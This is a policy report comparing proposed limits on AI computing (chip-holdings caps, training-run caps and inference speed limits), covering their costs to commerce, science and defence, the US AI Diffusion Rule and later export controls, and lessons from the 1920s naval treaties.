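When a company runs a model for its customers, it can watch for misuse and suspend accounts. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that fifteen already had a commercial product to build on. But it rated none of them adequate against a well-resourced state that runs the model itself. When people run public weights on their own machines, no provider monitors them, and they can remove the model's safeguards with further training. Ansari concludes that the remaining option is to govern the hardware. This is the strongest argument for capping chip holdings as well as training runs.

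### How much would a holdings cap help?

Some dangerous uses need very little hardware. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes about 1,000 gigabytes and fits on thirteen H100s. Even the strictest proposal would let someone own sixteen H100s without registering them. If the model used 100 billion of its weights for each token, those sixteen chips, running at 10% of their peak speed, could produce about 680 million tokens a day.

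AISI's simulated attack on a company network would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, and sixteen H100s could make about 23 attempts of that length each day. A state cannot set its cap on chip holdings low enough to prevent this. Someone who wants instructions for a single biological weapon might need even less computing power.

A holdings cap high enough for ordinary services would also allow large-scale misuse. Under the assumptions above, a state with 500,000 H100s could run 5 million copies, so a secret project that took 1% of the hardware could run 50,000 copies. Under a cap of 10 million H100s, the same share could run a million. Limiting a whole state to 1,000 copies would require a cap of about 100 H100s.

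Falling costs would further weaken a cap on chip holdings. Ruiloba Portilla found that the cost of running a standard set of tests at a given level of ability fell about 73-fold a year, though other ways of averaging the same data gave very different rates. Some of that fall comes from cheaper hardware, which doesn't change what a fixed stock of chips can do. But smaller and more efficient models let the same chips run more copies, so the cap would need regular tightening.

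The case for concentrating on training is that new models seem to bring more new dangers than extra inference does. AISI tested successive models on the simulated company network with the same limit of 10 million tokens. The average number of steps completed, out of 32, rose almost sixfold in eighteen months, from 1.7 for GPT-4o in August 2024 to 9.8 for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Giving a model ten times as many tokens raised the number by at most 59%. Two closed models released in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen.

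This comparison suggests that stopping new models would prevent more than rationing the old ones, though it doesn't isolate the effect of larger training runs, because the newer models also had better algorithms and data. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a cap on training runs that held back the next generation would reduce what a state could achieve with its existing chips.

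A cap on chip holdings is most useful against dangers that grow with the number of copies of a model that can run at once, such as thousands of simultaneous cyberattacks or a large automated research programme. It does little against a single catastrophic act that a few copies could help plan.

### A limit on inference speed

*Keep the Future Human* proposes a third option, a speed limit of 10^20 FLOP/s for running any one AI system. Aguirre calculates this speed by dividing the computation used to produce each output by the time since the previous output. For a model in steady use, this is roughly the speed of the cluster running it. The limit would apply to existing models as well as new ones, and governments could lower it without making anyone give up chips.

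At its proposed level, though, the limit would permit everything in the worked example. A single copy uses about 10^13 FLOP/s, a ten-millionth of the limit. Even if all half a million copies counted as one system, their hardware's peak speed would be only half the limit. Aguirre's companion cap of 10^27 FLOP would restrict long reasoning in principle, because it covers all the computation behind an output, including inference. But a model trained with 9 × 10^26 FLOP would still have 10^26 FLOP left for inference, enough for 500 trillion tokens if it had 100 billion active weights.

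The main difficulty is deciding what counts as one system. Copies that exchange results and contribute to a common output would count as one system under Aguirre's definition. Copies that attacked unrelated targets might count separately, and the rule would then not limit their number. The rule is therefore better suited to preventing one enormous, fast, coordinated intelligence, which is Aguirre's main concern, than to preventing widespread misuse. He acknowledges that some powerful and dangerous systems might still be possible under his limits.

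Enforcement would also be difficult. Allowing chips to connect only to approved partners would not limit copies of a model working on separate tasks, because those copies don't need to be connected. Scher and Thiergart add that limiting connections between chips is an unreliable way to keep large models from running, because a small model working on a long text can need as much memory as a large model working on a short one. An inspector who allowed enough connections for the small model would therefore also allow the large model to run on short texts.

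*Keep the Future Human* also suggests metering, in which each chip would perform a fixed amount of work and then need new permission from a remote authority. That could limit a country's total inference, however owners divided up their chips. It would require a tamper-resistant meter on every chip, including those already sold, and an accurate register to show that none were missing. Inspectors who had put all this in place would have done most of the work of enforcing a cap on chip holdings.

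A much lower speed limit would catch more. Koopmanschap and Barten list a second threshold in *A Narrow Path*, at 10^17 FLOP/s, above which a system would need a licence or monitoring. That is the speed of about 100 H100s, enough to run 1,000 copies in the example. As a hard limit, it would make large coordinated swarms illegal, but any popular chatbot would also exceed it many times over. It would also work against IFP's proposal to move computing from risky research to customers.

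## What would each limit cost commerce, science and defence?

The same chips can train a model, test an idea or answer a customer's question, so the harm a limit does depends on how their owners divide them among these uses. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and $1.8 billion on computing for inference. Only about $480 million of the $5 billion went on final training runs, which produce the models a company releases. The rest went on experiments, unreleased models and generating training data. The largest final run, for GPT-4.5, probably occupied 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for three to five months.

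In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) made the same estimate for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, after both published accounts for their stock-market listings. The table combines these results with Epoch AI's figures for inference. The Chinese figures cover slightly different months, so their values in the last column are approximate.

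| Company and period | Research computing | Inference computing | Final runs, share of research | Final runs, share of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 9.6% | 7% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 22.6% | 18% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 12.3% | 12% |

OpenAI's figures come from documents it showed investors before the year ended, and they omit the computing Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products. All the figures measure spending, not FLOP. Final runs keep chips busier than experiments do, so their share of FLOP is probably larger than their share of spending.

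OpenAI has since moved towards inference. It split its computing about evenly between research and inference in 2025 (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research computing that year and $2.7 billion on inference. In the first half of 2026, less than a third of its $8.9 billion computing bill went on serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026).

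Positron AI says inference makes up two-thirds of all AI workloads, according to *Inference drives two-thirds of AI workloads, changing chip deployment* (Knight, 2026). Positron sells servers for inference, so it has a commercial interest in a high figure. But the figure could be right even though inference's share is much lower at Anthropic, because most chips belong to or serve companies that do less research. Epoch AI estimated in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the five best-equipped developers used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Much of the rest was probably used to choose posts and advertisements for social media, generate images and run open-weight models.

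If those five developers use half of the world's AI hardware and devote a tenth of that half to final runs, a run cap would directly affect about 5% of the world's AI computing. The share would be larger under Aguirre's counting rule, which includes the computation used to write training data. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that a leading company would use 20% of its computing for such data in 2027. Many experiments are also done only to prepare for a large run, so a company that couldn't do the run would have less reason to pay for them.

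A cap on chip holdings affects every use of computing, but it could leave experiments and customers short well before it limited the size of training runs. A company whose final runs take 7% of its computing could make a run ten times as large without buying more chips, by taking hardware away from experiments and customers. Epoch AI made a similar point about a slowdown in investment, which it said developers could offset for a year or two by giving training a larger share of their computing.

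### What a freeze would cost commerce

Investors are paying for rapid growth. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026, *The Compute Coalition*) expected the largest American technology companies to spend some $670 billion on AI data centres in 2026, about 2% of US GDP. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter (Josh You, 2026, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*) and plans to spend up to $567 billion (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

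*Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens was growing faster than the world's capacity to produce them. The price of renting a chip for an hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

A freeze at today's holdings would therefore block the next delivery of chips. Owners could add working capacity only by installing chips they had already bought. By the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 16 million were running, so a freeze then would have let working capacity grow by a quarter.

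A higher cap would not delay the effect for long. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Sales have grown more slowly since 2024, at about 2.5-fold a year, and if that continued, the stock's growth would gradually slow to the same rate.

| Cap, as a multiple of today's holdings | Time to reach it at 3.3-fold growth | Time to reach it at 2.5-fold growth |
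|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None |
| 2 | 7 months | 9 months |
| 5 | 16 months | 21 months |
| 10 | 23 months | 30 months |

A year after a freeze, owners would have 30–40% of the computing power they would otherwise have had. Services could still improve a little. Li's figures in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* imply that each unit of computing ran about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. If a cap counted only FLOP/s, owners could keep some of that improvement by replacing old chips with new ones that had better memory and links.

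A cap of 500,000 H100-equivalents would do far more harm. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 even SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five leading developers, used 615,000. OpenAI used about 1.7 million, roughly half of them to serve around a billion people. A state with 500,000 could not have run ChatGPT at that scale even if it had used all its chips for it.

The United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing since 2022, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If the world's stock has grown 2.6-fold since the end of 2025, the American share is now about 37 million H100-equivalents, and even a cap of 10 million would require the country to give up nearly three-quarters of it.

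Delay costs much less than prohibition. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100-megawatt American data centre worth about $10 billion over its life, and found that each year of delay cost about $550 million, or 5.5% of that value. But they assumed that only one site was delayed while its competitors carried on. If every site were delayed, owners of existing data centres could charge more for scarce computing, and customers would pay much of the cost.

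### What a run cap would cost commerce

A run cap would leave all this hardware in use, but some of it might lose value. The record size for an AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and one purpose of such sites is to train larger models. If developers could no longer train larger models, they would have paid to link distant parts of a site with fast connections that inference doesn't need.

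The chips would probably keep most of their value while demand for inference exceeds supply. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. A developer can thus find another user for a training cluster. But Anthropic may want the chips partly for training, so the price doesn't show how much a cluster would rent for if it were used only for inference.

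A cluster cap would have a similar cost. The owner of a site with 300,000 H100s could divide it into three groups of 100,000 and keep serving customers, because copies of a model don't need to be connected. The cap might also save companies money. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the hardware cost of the leading systems rose 1.9-fold a year, partly because companies kept buying more chips for each system.

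The greater drawback of a run cap is the loss of better models. Customers clearly value them. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, as demand for coding and agents grew rapidly. But larger runs are only one source of improvement. OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, so a cap set at the size of GPT-4.5 would not have prevented GPT-5. MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP would cause much greater losses, since it is lower than the computation used to train some open-weight models from 2025.

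A company whose models stopped improving could also lose customers to cheaper rivals that caught up. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, but the company must keep paying for the computing it has ordered.

Wenger argues in Continuations that a slowdown would be good for AI companies. He thinks businesses are years away from absorbing what current models can do, so a slowdown would let revenue catch up with spending. He admits it would probably cause a stock-market correction, but prefers one now to a worse one later.

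Because inference capacity is short, this argument supports a run cap better than it supports Wenger's own limit on data centres. Companies need more chips to serve businesses that adopt existing models, so a limit on construction would hold back that adoption too. A run cap could ease the shortage if companies moved research hardware to inference. If OpenAI had moved half of its research hardware in 2025, it could have served about 50% more demand.

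### Science

Most specialised scientific models take far less compute to train than the proposed run caps allow. The table's figures for AlphaFold 2, GraphCast and MACE-MP-0 are upper limits, calculated from the number of chips and the training time, assuming the chips always ran at full speed. The figure for ESM3 is the total published by its developer, EvolutionaryScale, and the figure for Evo 2 is 6 × the number of weights × the number of training tokens.

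| Model | Year | Use | Training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 2021 | Predicting protein structures | At most 8 × 10^21 FLOP |
| GraphCast | 2023 | Forecasting weather | At most 2 × 10^22 FLOP |
| MACE-MP-0 | 2023 | Simulating materials | Less than 10^22 FLOP |
| ESM3 | 2024 | Designing proteins | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Evo 2 | 2025 | Modelling genomes | About 2 × 10^24 FLOP |

A weather model could use 50 times as much computation as GraphCast and still comply with MIRI's cap. The two large biology models would exceed that cap and need an exemption, but they would be legal under the next-lowest proposed cap, 10^25 FLOP. Forecasters also need little hardware to use weather models like GraphCast, which can make a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single Google chip.

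A holdings cap would count many of the chips in national research computers. Britain's Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each about as fast as an H100, and Germany's JUPITER has about 24,000. JUPITER would take up 0.24% of a cap of 10 million H100-equivalents, but nearly 5% of a cap of 500,000. These percentages understate the effect on scientists who rent their computing, because they would have to compete for scarce chips with companies that can pay more. Traditional weather simulations run mostly on ordinary processors, which a cap on AI chips would not count.

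Protecting specialised models would not fully protect science, because researchers increasingly use general ones. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that 17% of biology preprints acknowledge the use of language models, nearly as many as acknowledge specialised tools such as AlphaFold. In mathematics, the share of preprints that acknowledge AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution. Some of that rise may reflect greater openness about using AI, but it still suggests that a run cap, by delaying the next general model, could hold mathematicians back more than any limit on specialised models would.

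### Defence

Little is publicly known about how many AI chips armed forces and intelligence agencies use. In 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The combined maximum of $800 million is about what Anthropic now spends on computing in a week, though classified programmes could be much larger.

**Intelligence analysis** mainly needs many chips. Analysts run trained models over images, recordings and documents, so they need more hardware as the material increases. The Pentagon's Project Maven began in 2017 with software to find objects in drone footage. Under the assumptions used earlier to count copies of a large model, 10,000 H100s could produce about 430 billion tokens a day. A strict holdings cap could restrict this work, while a run cap would affect only the quality of future models.

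**Simulation** needs many chips with fast links but may involve no training. The American nuclear weapons laboratories use the supercomputer El Capitan to study weapons that the country no longer tests. It has more than 44,000 AMD processors, each about as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. A run cap would not affect these simulations. A cluster cap of 10,000 H100-equivalents would prohibit El Capitan, and under a national holdings cap of 500,000, the machine would use about 9% of the allowance.

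**Cyber defence** needs many chips and the newest models. In a test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by working backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. Defenders therefore have to find and repair flaws before attackers get equally capable models. The best closed models currently give defenders a lead of six or seven months over open-weight ones.

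A run cap could remove that lead, because open-weight developers could catch up with closed models that had stopped growing. The cap would also deny attackers the next generation of models, so defenders would lose overall only if existing models could find flaws faster than people could fix them. There is little sign of that so far. Polls in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident, according to Epoch AI.

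### Cheaper designs

A limit on growth would let owners keep the chips they already have. If states let those holdings grow by 50% a year, the holdings would take nearly three years to grow as much as they would in one year at a 3.3-fold annual rate. The model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues implies that a data centre would lose about 11% of its value if it opened two years late.

Chipmakers would still have to cut production if growth were limited to 50% a year. If the world's stock grew from 20 million to 52 million H100-equivalents in the past year, they added 32 million, and the limit would allow only 26 million more in the next year. It would also reduce the danger less than a freeze, since the stock would be 7.6 times as large after five years.

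Early notice of a limit would reduce wasted investment. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre usually takes one to two years to build and a leading chip factory four to five. TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. But companies could also use the notice period to stockpile chips.

If the cap were generous, exempting sectors such as hospitals, weather services and universities would free little hardware from it. But inspectors would have to check what the exempt machines were doing, as they would with an exemption for military tasks, because a scientific supercomputer could also be used for large training runs. JUPITER, for example, could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 12 days at 40% of its peak speed.

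An exemption for scientific models would be hardest to justify in biology, because a model that designs useful proteins might also help someone design a weapon. The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences if the training used more than 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the threshold for other models.

**Slow links** between groups of chips could let a state keep many chips for inference. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips, with fast links only inside each group. A group of 128 H100s has about 10,000 gigabytes of memory, ten times what a trillion-weight model needs at one byte per weight. Companies could serve large models from these groups, and intelligence agencies could use them to analyse documents. El Capitan would need an exemption, because its simulations depend on fast links between thousands of chips.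 Training methods that need little communication between groups would make the restriction less reliable, unless inspectors kept the links between groups very slow.

**Inference-only chips** would avoid that problem if manufacturers could make them incapable of training. Scher and Thiergart recommend starting to develop such chips early. Companies already sell chips designed for inference, but these may still be able to train models, so inspectors would have to test whether the restriction works.

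Such hardware could be popular with companies. Positron says that operators can install its servers in modular data centres within 90 to 120 days of having land and power, whereas Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a major American data centre typically takes about two years from approval to operation. Inspectors would find it harder to track small sites that companies could assemble in a few months, and if the number of these sites were unlimited, a state could run as many copies of an existing dangerous model as it could afford.

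## What happened when the United States capped chips by country?

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the United States issued an export rule that limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, came closer to a cap on chip holdings than any proposal or law compared earlier. It appeared in the Federal Register on January 15, and exporters had until May 15 to comply. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

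### One allowance for most of the world

The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, but relaxed this for some destinations. Companies based in 18 listed allies, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could generally buy chips without a licence if they certified how they would use them. China and other countries under a US arms embargo stayed under the existing controls, and BIS would normally refuse applications to export to them. Every other country received the same allowance, a total of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. BIS could raise this by up to 100% for a government that gave assurances about protecting the chips.

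The allowance limited a country's "installed base", so a chip that broke or left the country would stop counting. But BIS planned to track the total using its own export licences. Each applicant had to attach a firm purchase order, and BIS would add up the orders, publish the running total and refuse further licences once a country reached its limit. The text is somewhat inconsistent about the period covered, since it sets a three-year total but elsewhere describes adding up the chips licensed "in a given calendar year".

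BIS would have counted only exports after the rule took effect, so it needed no declaration of existing chips and no inspectors to check one. This avoided the hardest step in verifying a cap on holdings. But its count would have measured what a country imported under licence, which could differ widely from what the country held. The count would also have missed any later smuggling of those chips elsewhere.

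The allowance did not depend on a country's population. It came to about one H100 for every 29,000 people in India and one for every eight in Iceland.

### What 790 million TPP could train

An H100 scores about 15,800 TPP, so the allowance converts as follows:

> 790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 50,000 H100s

If a country put all of them to work on one training run for 100 days, at 40% of peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, they would perform:

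> 50,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP

The rule set the threshold for the most advanced models at 10^26 operations. A capped country could have passed it in about 59 days.

BIS wanted buyers in capped countries to be able to develop "any AI models short of the frontier". The allowance fit that goal better than the comparison with 10^26 suggests. Grok 4, from 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and 50,000 H100s would have needed almost ten months to match it. Few commercial developers would run a single job for that long, and a country's chips would normally belong to several owners with other uses for them. But 8-bit arithmetic would have cut the run to less than five months.

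The figure was also fixed for three years. If algorithms improved threefold a year, a run of 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP in early 2027 would match a run of about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP using early 2025 methods. Faster chips would not have loosened the limit in the same way, because BIS set it in TPP.

### Chips outside the country cap

A country could lawfully have received far more than 50,000 H100s, because several kinds of sale did not count against its allowance.

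Small orders needed no licence and did not count towards the national cap. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) put the limit for these orders at roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs. The rule set it at 26.9 million TPP a year for each owner, and buyers had to certify that they were within it. Even so, thirty separate owners buying the maximum could have brought as many chips into a country in one year as the cap allowed in three.

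Companies could also apply for approval as "validated end users" by accepting security requirements and a government review. A company based in a capped country could get a separate allowance for each country where it built data centres. These allowances rose every quarter until 2027, and several approved companies could operate in the same country. The table converts the main limits to H100s and shows the largest training run those chips could complete in 100 days at 40% of peak speed.

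| Buyer | Limit in TPP | H100s | Run in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small buyer, each year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Capped country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Capped country with full assurances | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| One approved company in one country, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| One approved company in one country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 | 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP |

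By 2027, a single approved company could have owned more than six times as much hardware as the cap allowed its entire country. BIS set the company limits to stay about 12 months, or one generation, behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need. It was willing to allow large clusters in capped countries if it knew the owner and had approved the security.

Cloud companies based in the United States or a listed ally faced percentage limits instead. An approved company could place at most 25% of its AI computing power outside those countries, and at most 7% in any one country outside them. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. Under the 7% limit, a company with 2 million H100s could have put 140,000 in one capped country, nearly three times the national allowance. As the company grew, it could have placed more chips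 abroad, but the balance between countries would have stayed roughly the same.

The country cap mainly limited buyers who had not gone through American vetting. It gave companies and governments a reason to accept American security rules, and BIS named this as one of the cap's purposes.

### A training threshold for model weights

Besides limiting hardware, the rule required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with 10^26 operations or more. BIS would normally refuse the licence unless the recipient was in the United States or a listed ally, or belonged to a company based there.

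The control also applied to models that foreign companies trained abroad on chips made with American technology. The threshold did not prohibit training, so a developer in a capped country could have trained a model above it, but would then have needed American permission to send the weights to another country.

One part of the US rule limited training runs. Buyers in allied countries who used the licence exemption had to promise not to rent out enough computing for a company from elsewhere to train a closed model above 10^26 operations. A cap on chips within a country's borders would still let its companies rent computing abroad, and this promise closed part of that loophole, though a developer in Poland or India could still rent computing in Germany for smaller runs.

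The definition had to deal with some of the counting problems that a run cap would face. Later fine-tuning counted toward the total, but collecting and curating the training data did not. BIS exempted models with public weights, as well as private fine-tuned versions of them if the extra training stayed below 2 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the original total, whichever was higher. BIS also planned to exempt closed models weaker than the best public one, because nobody would have a reason to steal them. As public models improved, the control would have covered fewer closed ones.

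BIS called training computation "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and promised to consider better measures if they appeared.

### The objections and the replies

Some of the strongest protests came from allies. On the day the US government released the rule, the European commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič objected that it restricted sales to some EU members and their companies. They said the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The list of allies included only ten of the EU's 27 members, leaving out countries such as Poland and Portugal. A German company that bought chips under the exemption would have had to promise not to transfer them to a Polish company without American permission, even though goods normally move freely between the two countries.

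BIS had chosen the countries on its list by two tests. A government needed measures to prevent diversion of the technology, and the country needed an "ecosystem" that would encourage companies to use advanced AI in the common interest of the United States and its allies. A government could try to meet the first test by tightening its controls, but the second is much harder to measure, and a country that failed it would have had little idea how to qualify.

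Nvidia called the rule misguided and complained that it covered technology already common in gaming computers. The White House had already pointed out that the "overwhelming majority" of chip orders fell below the 1,700-GPU limit, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organisations. This answers small buyers' concerns well but a chip maker's less so, since a few very large orders can account for most of the chips sold.

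Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued in February 2025 that quantity limits would push the capped countries towards Chinese suppliers. The risk was small in the short term, because China could not make enough chips to replace American ones. But a government planning data centres for the next decade might have hesitated to depend on a supplier that could cap its purchases.

In the rule's text, BIS argued that controlling China alone left gaps, because Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy chips. It also argued that spreading the largest clusters and newest models gradually would let governments learn the risks of each generation before it was everywhere. The rule did not restrict using models over the internet, so people in capped countries could still use the best ones. This weakens the claim that the rule would have denied them the benefits of AI. Such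 access would not have reassured a government that wanted to own its computing, because it depends on a foreign company and the laws that govern that company.

### Rescinded before it took effect

On May 13, 2025, the Commerce Department told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and promised a replacement, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). The department argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The decision came amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

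These reasons concern the harm the caps posed to US sales and alliances, and are not evidence that the caps were impossible to administer. There is also no evidence that the caps would have worked, since no country reached its allowance under an enforced cap and BIS never had to refuse an order because of one.

The rule does show that officials can write a holdings limit in enough detail for companies to prepare for it. It set out a unit that works across different chips, a way to count sales and a procedure for raising the limit. It also exempted factories and warehouses, where chips awaiting shipment to customers abroad would otherwise have used up a country's allowance. Treaty negotiators could borrow much of this.

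The US caps are weaker evidence about how states would respond to a treaty. The United States imposed them as a supplier, without the consent of the capped countries, and accepted no limit on its own total. A government that resented this arrangement might accept a cap that also applied to the United States, or it might reject that too, and we can't tell which from the protests. We also can't learn from the caps whether inspectors could verify a state's holdings, because the plan relied on sellers' paperwork rather than inspections of everything a country owned.

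Even the rescission was incomplete. The rule remained in the regulations, and companies were unsure which parts still applied. For example, the Diffusion Rule had moved a November 2023 licence requirement for sales to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies to a different part of the regulations, so exporters asked whether it had lapsed with the rest, according to Holland & Knight (2026). BIS answered on May 31, 2026, more than a year after the rescission, that the requirement still applied (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

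### From a common cap to separate deals

The administration turned to agreements with individual governments and companies. During President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips or their equivalent.

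A GB300 is more than twice as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, so each authorisation covered over 70,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than the Diffusion Rule's basic allowance for a whole country over three years. The Diffusion Rule could also have permitted sales of this size, because an approved company would have had its own allowance of 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025. The main change was in how a buyer got permission. Under the Diffusion Rule, a company could look up its limit in a published table. Afterwards, a country without a deal could not tell how many chips it would be allowed.

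The government had difficulty finishing a general replacement. In 2026, officials considered a draft that set different requirements depending on the number of chips involved. BIS sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" for White House review on February 26, then withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In its regulatory agenda, the government had promised only "a more streamlined framework", so it is unclear whether the draft and the withdrawn rule were the same text.

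### A ratio for sales to China

In January 2026 the government adopted a different kind of quantity limit, this time for China. The Bureau of Industry and Security had normally refused licences for chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it would consider applications case by case if the seller met several conditions, including that total shipments of a product to China and Macau not exceed 50% of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States.

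The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same computing speed. If Nvidia had delivered 400,000 H200s to American customers, it could have sought licences to sell 200,000 to China. That is four times as many H100-equivalents as the Diffusion Rule's basic cap would have allowed India.

A cap set as a ratio grows with the American market, so officials don't have to forecast how many chips a frontier developer will need. But this cap applied to each product separately, and it did not limit China's total holdings or count the chips China made for itself. The 50% figure is also a poor measure of the balance between the two countries, because American companies could buy newer chips that the rule did not make available to China. Once American companies stopped buying H200s, the allowance for that chip would stop growing.

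Sellers also had to show that exports would not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test samples from each shipment, and the buyer had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely. A seller that met all the conditions got a review but was not guaranteed a licence.

### Limits on rented computing in late 2026

In November 2026 the government formally removed the Diffusion Rule's country caps. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, notes that the old rule "has never been enforced". The new rule also removed the control on model weights, along with its threshold of 10^26 operations. According to Morrison Foerster, the old framework's exemption for chip factories and warehouses survives, and American controls still apply worldwide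 to chips that foreign companies make with American technology.

The new rule is mainly about renting. Sellers need a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide a significant amount of computing to companies based in China or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, that many chips would perform just under 10^25 FLOP in a year. BIS reviews applications case by case, so the threshold is closer to a trigger for monitoring than to a cap. Data centres that already provided such access have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS exempted the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies use.

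The threshold covers computing at one data centre or across "linked" ones, meaning sites that share resources and balance their work as a unified whole. This resembles the definition of a cluster in Scher and colleagues' treaty draft and has the same difficulty with low-communication training. If ten unrelated operators each rented 750 H100s to the same Chinese developer, each would be below the limit. Together, the chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a little over a year, assuming slow links did not reduce efficiency. It is unclear whether joint work on one model would make the ten sites "linked".

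The rule also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion too high. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. These countries no longer face a published national maximum, but local companies need a licence that their American competitors there do not. BIS can add countries to the group and has warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter controls on chips. It is accepting comments on the rule until January 19, 2027.

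## What did naval and nuclear treaties show about limiting single items and totals?

The treaties that limited five navies from 1922 to 1936 provide evidence of how states behave under a working limit, unlike the American chip caps, which never took effect. The treaties restricted the size of single ships and, for some types, the total tonnage of the fleet as well, so outcomes can be compared with and without a limit on the total.

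### Two limits on battleships, one on cruisers

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922. The text, in ibiblio's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), measures a ship by its displacement, the weight of water it pushes aside, when it is ready for sea but carries no fuel or reserve boiler water. The main limits, in tons, were:

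| Type of ship | Largest single ship | Total, US and Britain (each) | Total, Japan | Total, France and Italy (each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships and battlecruisers | 35,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 |
| Aircraft carriers | 27,000, or 33,000 for two of them | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 |
| Cruisers and other warships | 10,000 | None | None | None |

A limit on one ship resembles a cluster cap, because it restricts how much power an owner can concentrate in a single unit. A limit on total tonnage resembles a holdings cap. The treaty had no equivalent of a run cap, because it did not restrict what a navy did with its ships.

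The treaty required real cuts in battleships. It named every battleship that each navy could keep. The United States, Britain and Japan had to disable the rest within six months, by removing the guns, ammunition, aiming instruments and either the armour or the engines, and finish scrapping them within another year. With a few exceptions, no signatory could start a new battleship for ten years. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, puts the number of battleships eliminated at seventy, including ships still under construction or only planned.

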